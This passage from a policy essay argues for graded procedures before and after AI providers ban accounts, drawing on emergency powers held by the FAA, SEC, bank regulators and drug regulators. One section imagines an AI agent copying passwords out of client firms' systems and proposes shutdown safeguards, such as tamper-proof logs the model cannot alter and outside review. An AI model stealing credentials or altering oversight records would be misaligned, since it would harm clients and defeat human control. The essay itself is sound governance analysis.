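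Accounts stay closed during an appeal, so the risk is that a reviewer will wrongly restore an abuser's access. Suppose that 10,000 banned users appeal, of whom 2,000 are innocent, and that reviewers restore 1,800 of the innocent users and 160 of the abusers. If access is worth 200 dollars a day to each innocent user, those restored gain 360,000 dollars a day in total. If the abusers are spammers who each do 10 dollars of harm a day, the mistakes cost 1,600 dollars a day. If each abuser does 50,000 dollars of harm a day, the mistakes cost eight million dollars a day. Providers should still hear appeals of the most serious bans, because refusing would abandon the people who face the worst accusations, but they should require a second reviewer and watch restored accounts closely.

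### Emergency powers in other fields

Requiring an outsider's approval before every urgent cutoff would be dangerous. In other fields, officials can usually act first and justify themselves later, under fixed limits.

| Power | Who acts | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding a pilot | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Ruling on the emergency within 5 days of a petition, hearing within 30 days |
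| Suspending a medicine | The US health secretary in person | Expedited hearing |
| Suspending an indicted bank official | Banking regulator | Hearing within 30 days of a request, decision within 60 more |
| Halting trading in a share | SEC | Automatic end after ten business days |

Pilots must surrender their certificates as soon as they receive an emergency order. They then have two days to ask a separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, to rule that there was no emergency, according to its *How to file Emergency Appeals*. Pilots who don't win that ruling can't fly until the hearing, so the appeal doesn't put a dangerous pilot back in the air.

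A 1966 law let bank regulators suspend an official charged with a crime of dishonesty without any hearing before or after. A court found this unconstitutional in 1976, and Congress added a hearing after the suspension, so regulators could still act first. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the new procedure in *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), even though an official could wait up to 90 days for a decision after requesting a hearing.

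That is a long time to be suspended from a job, but the bank president was suspended only after a grand jury indicted him. Stevens reasoned that an independent body's finding of probable cause showed the suspension was not arbitrary. An AI provider that acts on its own software's score has no such independent finding. It might have good outside evidence in some cases, such as a match with a known child-abuse image. Otherwise, it should decide much faster than a bank regulator.

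Time limits on a suspension work only if officials can't renew it at will. The SEC suspended trading in the shares of Canadian Javelin, a company under investigation for market manipulation, from April 1975 to May 1976 by issuing 37 consecutive orders. Samuel Sloan, a shareholder, challenged the practice in *SEC v. Sloan* (1978). Justice Rehnquist, writing for the Supreme Court, called summary suspension "an awesome power with a potentially devastating impact" and held that the SEC could suspend trading for no more than ten days for any single set of circumstances.

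The SEC could still order longer suspensions, but these required more procedure. An SEC staff memorandum (1978) listed a 90-day suspension that needed the president's approval and a 12-month suspension that needed notice, a hearing and findings of fact. An AI provider could similarly let a junior employee suspend an account for a day but require a senior one to extend it.

A suspension may continue to do damage even after it ends on time. When a ten-day suspension ends for shares that trade outside an exchange, dealers can't start quoting prices again until a broker has checked the company's information. An AI provider could similarly unlock an account but leave its API keys disabled or its prepaid credit missing, so the deadline should apply to restoring everything the user lost.

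Medicine offers an example of a gradual withdrawal. In 1977 the US health secretary used an emergency power for the first time to suspend phenformin, a diabetes drug that could cause a fatal build-up of acid in the blood. Officials estimated that it killed between four and 60 patients a month. Seven doctors and six patients sued to keep it available. In *Memorandum and Order*, Judge Corcoran refused to block the suspension and rejected the argument that an "imminent hazard" had to be a sudden crisis. He held that serious harm was enough if it was likely to occur before the ordinary procedure could finish.

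The secretary's criteria resembled the terms of the model. He considered how severe and how likely the harm was, what patients would risk if they lost the drug immediately, whether the ordinary procedure would probably lead to the same result, and whether other measures would work. He then gave doctors 90 days to move most patients to other treatments, and allowed limited supplies for the few who would gain more than they risked. If the estimate was right and usage stayed the same, between 12 and 180 people could have died in those 90 days. The secretary accepted some of that risk because stopping the drug abruptly was also dangerous.

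### A graded procedure

Taken together, the model and these examples support different procedures for different cases. The time limits in the table are suggestions.

| Case | Before the cutoff | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Severe and irreversible harm | Nothing; the provider suspends access at once | If the user objects, a new reviewer decides within three days, or access returns |
| Minor breach | A warning that identifies the conduct, and a week to reply | Suspension if the conduct continues |
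| Business with dependants, no emergency | Enough detail to find the offender, and 30 days to fix the problem or move | Reduced service while customers move elsewhere |
| Business with dependants, emergency | A call to a named contact, if there is time | The provider blocks only the key or end user involved where it can, and reviews within 24 hours |

The deadline in a severe case should start when the user objects. Anthropic bans about 63,000 accounts a day but receives only about 2,200 appeals. Checking every ban for five minutes would take more than 650 people working eight-hour days. Many owners of throwaway accounts will never object, although some will use software to object in bulk. The provider can limit bulk objections by asking users to prove they control the account's payment card or phone number.

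Automatic expiry is the riskiest part of this design. If a reviewer is ill and nobody notices, someone planning an attack could get their account back. But without expiry, an overworked company can leave an innocent user suspended indefinitely by doing nothing. Expiry gives it a strong reason to look at the file. To keep suspensions from lapsing by oversight, the system should alert a senior manager well before the deadline. The manager should be able to confirm the suspension on a modest standard, such as reasonable grounds for believing the accusation, and leave the final decision for later. As the SEC case shows, the provider should also need new evidence to suspend the same account again.

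Warnings for minor breaches carry little risk because waiting does less harm than cutting off access immediately when *h* is low, though providers need not warn repeat offenders again.

### Shutting down a model that misbehaves

Users' appeals should not delay the shutdown of a model that is itself dangerous. Suppose an AI agent working for thousands of firms starts copying passwords out of their systems. The users have done nothing wrong, but giving each of them a hearing before the shutdown would give the agent more time to copy passwords.

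A mistaken shutdown can still be very expensive, because *c* now covers everyone who relies on the model. If 100 million users would each lose a dollar a day and engineers see a one-in-five chance that the danger is real, the harm would have to exceed $400 million a day to justify a shutdown. If users could switch to an older model and lose only two cents a day each, the threshold would fall to $8 million. A provider that keeps a tested substitute ready can therefore act on much weaker evidence. It can also disable only the dangerous part, such as the agent's access to passwords, and leave ordinary chat running.

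The first safeguard limits who may order a shutdown. Under the *Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (1938), as amended, only the secretary or an acting secretary may suspend a medicine immediately, and they may not delegate the decision. This makes one person accountable, but three months passed between the petition to suspend phenformin and the order to do so. An AI agent could cause harm within hours. A provider therefore needs several people on call who can each stop a model at any hour, and a named executive who reviews the decision within a day.

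A model that has been switched off should stay off until someone decides to restart it, and restarting should be harder than stopping. The shutdown should not expire automatically, because nobody should have to act before a deadline to keep a dangerous model off. The company earns money while the model runs, so the executive who approves the restart should not be responsible for sales.

Whoever stops the model should record the time, the evidence and any milder measures they considered. The provider should store this log where the model cannot alter it. Staff should also record any warning the provider decided not to act on, since a provider may be more tempted to keep a profitable model running than to shut it down without cause.

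Someone outside the company can then examine the log, perhaps within 30 days, and publish a conclusion. An embedded evaluator such as METR would be well placed to do this if its agreement allowed. The provider should also tell customers what it fixed, which tests the model passed and what new restrictions apply.

Governments can give reasons without losing speed. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, and in June 2026 it withdrew Claude Fable 5 on the day it received the government's directive. Attaching a page of evidence to the directive need not have delayed the shutdown.

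### Whether procedure makes unchecked power respectable

Other critics think such safeguards achieve too little. They worry that a company can point to its appeal form as proof of fairness while changing almost none of its decisions. The campaign group No AI Lockout argues that a platform reconsidering a case under public pressure doesn't prove that its appeals system works. OpenAI's own description isn't reassuring, since the company writes that it reviews appeals "to confirm the outcome".

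In 1993 the FAA grounded Bob Hoover, a famous aerobatic pilot, although several doctors had found him fit to fly. After a public outcry, Congress created a quick review of emergency orders in April 2000. AVweb's *The “Hoover Dam”* looked at the first 24 petitions and found that no pilot or other certificate holder had won. Six petitions had failed on technicalities such as a missing copy of the order. In the others, the judge had to accept all of the FAA's factual claims as true.

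Baird, a flight dispatcher whose training records were incomplete, was one of those who lost. When the FAA raised the problem, she promptly sent certified proof of her training. The FAA didn't reply for five months, then issued an emergency order suspending her certificate. The judge found the agency's silence "quite dismaying" but upheld the order because he couldn't question the agency's facts. He later said it would be hard to think of any circumstances that could justify a stay.

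Congress had intended the review to restrain the FAA, but for those 24 people it had mostly added paperwork. Still, anyone could now count the failures and see which rule had caused them, and pilots' groups used this to press for changes. In 2012 the Safety Board allowed judges to consider a pilot's evidence disputing the emergency, according to *Final rule hones NTSB role in enforcement appeals*, published by the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA). The current rule, *Petition for review of Administrator's determination of emergency*, still requires the judge to assume that the FAA's allegations are true. The Board had refused to hold hearings on these petitions because it lacked the resources.

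The reform was small and took 12 years, too long to help a company that went out of business in the meantime. The trade group NBAA (2012) blamed the emergency procedure for the loss of several aviation companies with outstanding safety records. The critics are therefore right about any review in which the reviewer cannot question the facts. An AI provider's appeals will be meaningful only if the reviewer can test the evidence and restore the account. A review process that almost never changes the result needs an outside audit to determine whether the original decisions are excellent or the reviewers are not really reviewing them.

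### Competition as a substitute

Some people would rather rely on the market than on procedural safeguards. Customers who are treated badly can leave, and the fear of losing them should discourage a provider from banning people carelessly. Some customers do leave. In *Sudden OpenAI Account Ban with No Explanation*, a developer could not get a reason for a ban, even after a data protection request, and wrote that they had stopped building ChatGPT into products for customers. They called it "a huge risk" for the customers and for their own business.

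Leaving is much harder for someone who has built a lot on one service. The subscriber in *Account Deactivated* would have had to rebuild dozens of custom chatbots and agents elsewhere without access to the originals, and a competitor's low price would not have restored them. Such stories are individual cases, and there is little good evidence on how hard it is for an average customer to switch.

After Anthropic wrongly suspended the Argentine firm Belo, many commenters blamed the firm's technology chief for depending too heavily on Claude. Tom's Hardware called the criticism reasonable but noted that the same thing could have happened with a cloud company or a login service. Few firms can afford a backup for every supplier.

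Customers also can't easily choose the fairest provider, because providers don't publish the share of their bans that are wrong. A firm can easily compare prices and test scores but has to guess how likely it is to lose access by mistake. If providers published their error rates, competition would be a stronger check on mistaken bans.

For ordinary office work, running an open model on its own computers may protect a firm better than any appeals system, but nobody can cut off a poisoner who does the same. Easy switching between hosted models has a similar effect. It lowers *c* because an innocent customer can get back to work sooner, but it also lowers *h* because a banned abuser can go to a rival, so the ban prevents less harm. Competition can therefore reduce the consequences of mistakes, but it doesn't help a provider identify which accounts it has banned wrongly.

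### The freedom to choose customers

Providers can also object on principle that a private business should decide whom it serves. They may distrust a customer for reasons they can't prove, or want to save scarce computing power for someone else. A rule that forced them to serve everyone would burden them and might make them more reluctant to accept new customers.

Posner's case shows how the law can allow this freedom and still limit it. The contract renewed automatically unless the distributor gave notice by 3 June 1985. On that day the supplier asked for a decision, and the distributor replied that the contract was renewed. The next day the supplier treated the contract as ended, and it soon told the distributor's dealers. The distributor held at least $10 million worth of unsold staplers.

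Posner recognised that an order tying the supplier to the distributor for another year could harm the supplier, which was close to bankruptcy, but his court let the temporary order stand. The supplier had been free to choose its distributor, but it had signed a contract, and the distributor had invested in the relationship.

A firm that builds its product on Claude or ChatGPT makes a similar investment, usually with a weaker contract. Under the graded procedure, the provider could still turn away new customers, end a contract for commercial reasons on 30 days' notice, and act immediately against a serious danger. It would lose only the freedom to cut off a harmless customer overnight, and Anthropic already promises 30 days' notice in its standard business terms before ending a contract without cause.
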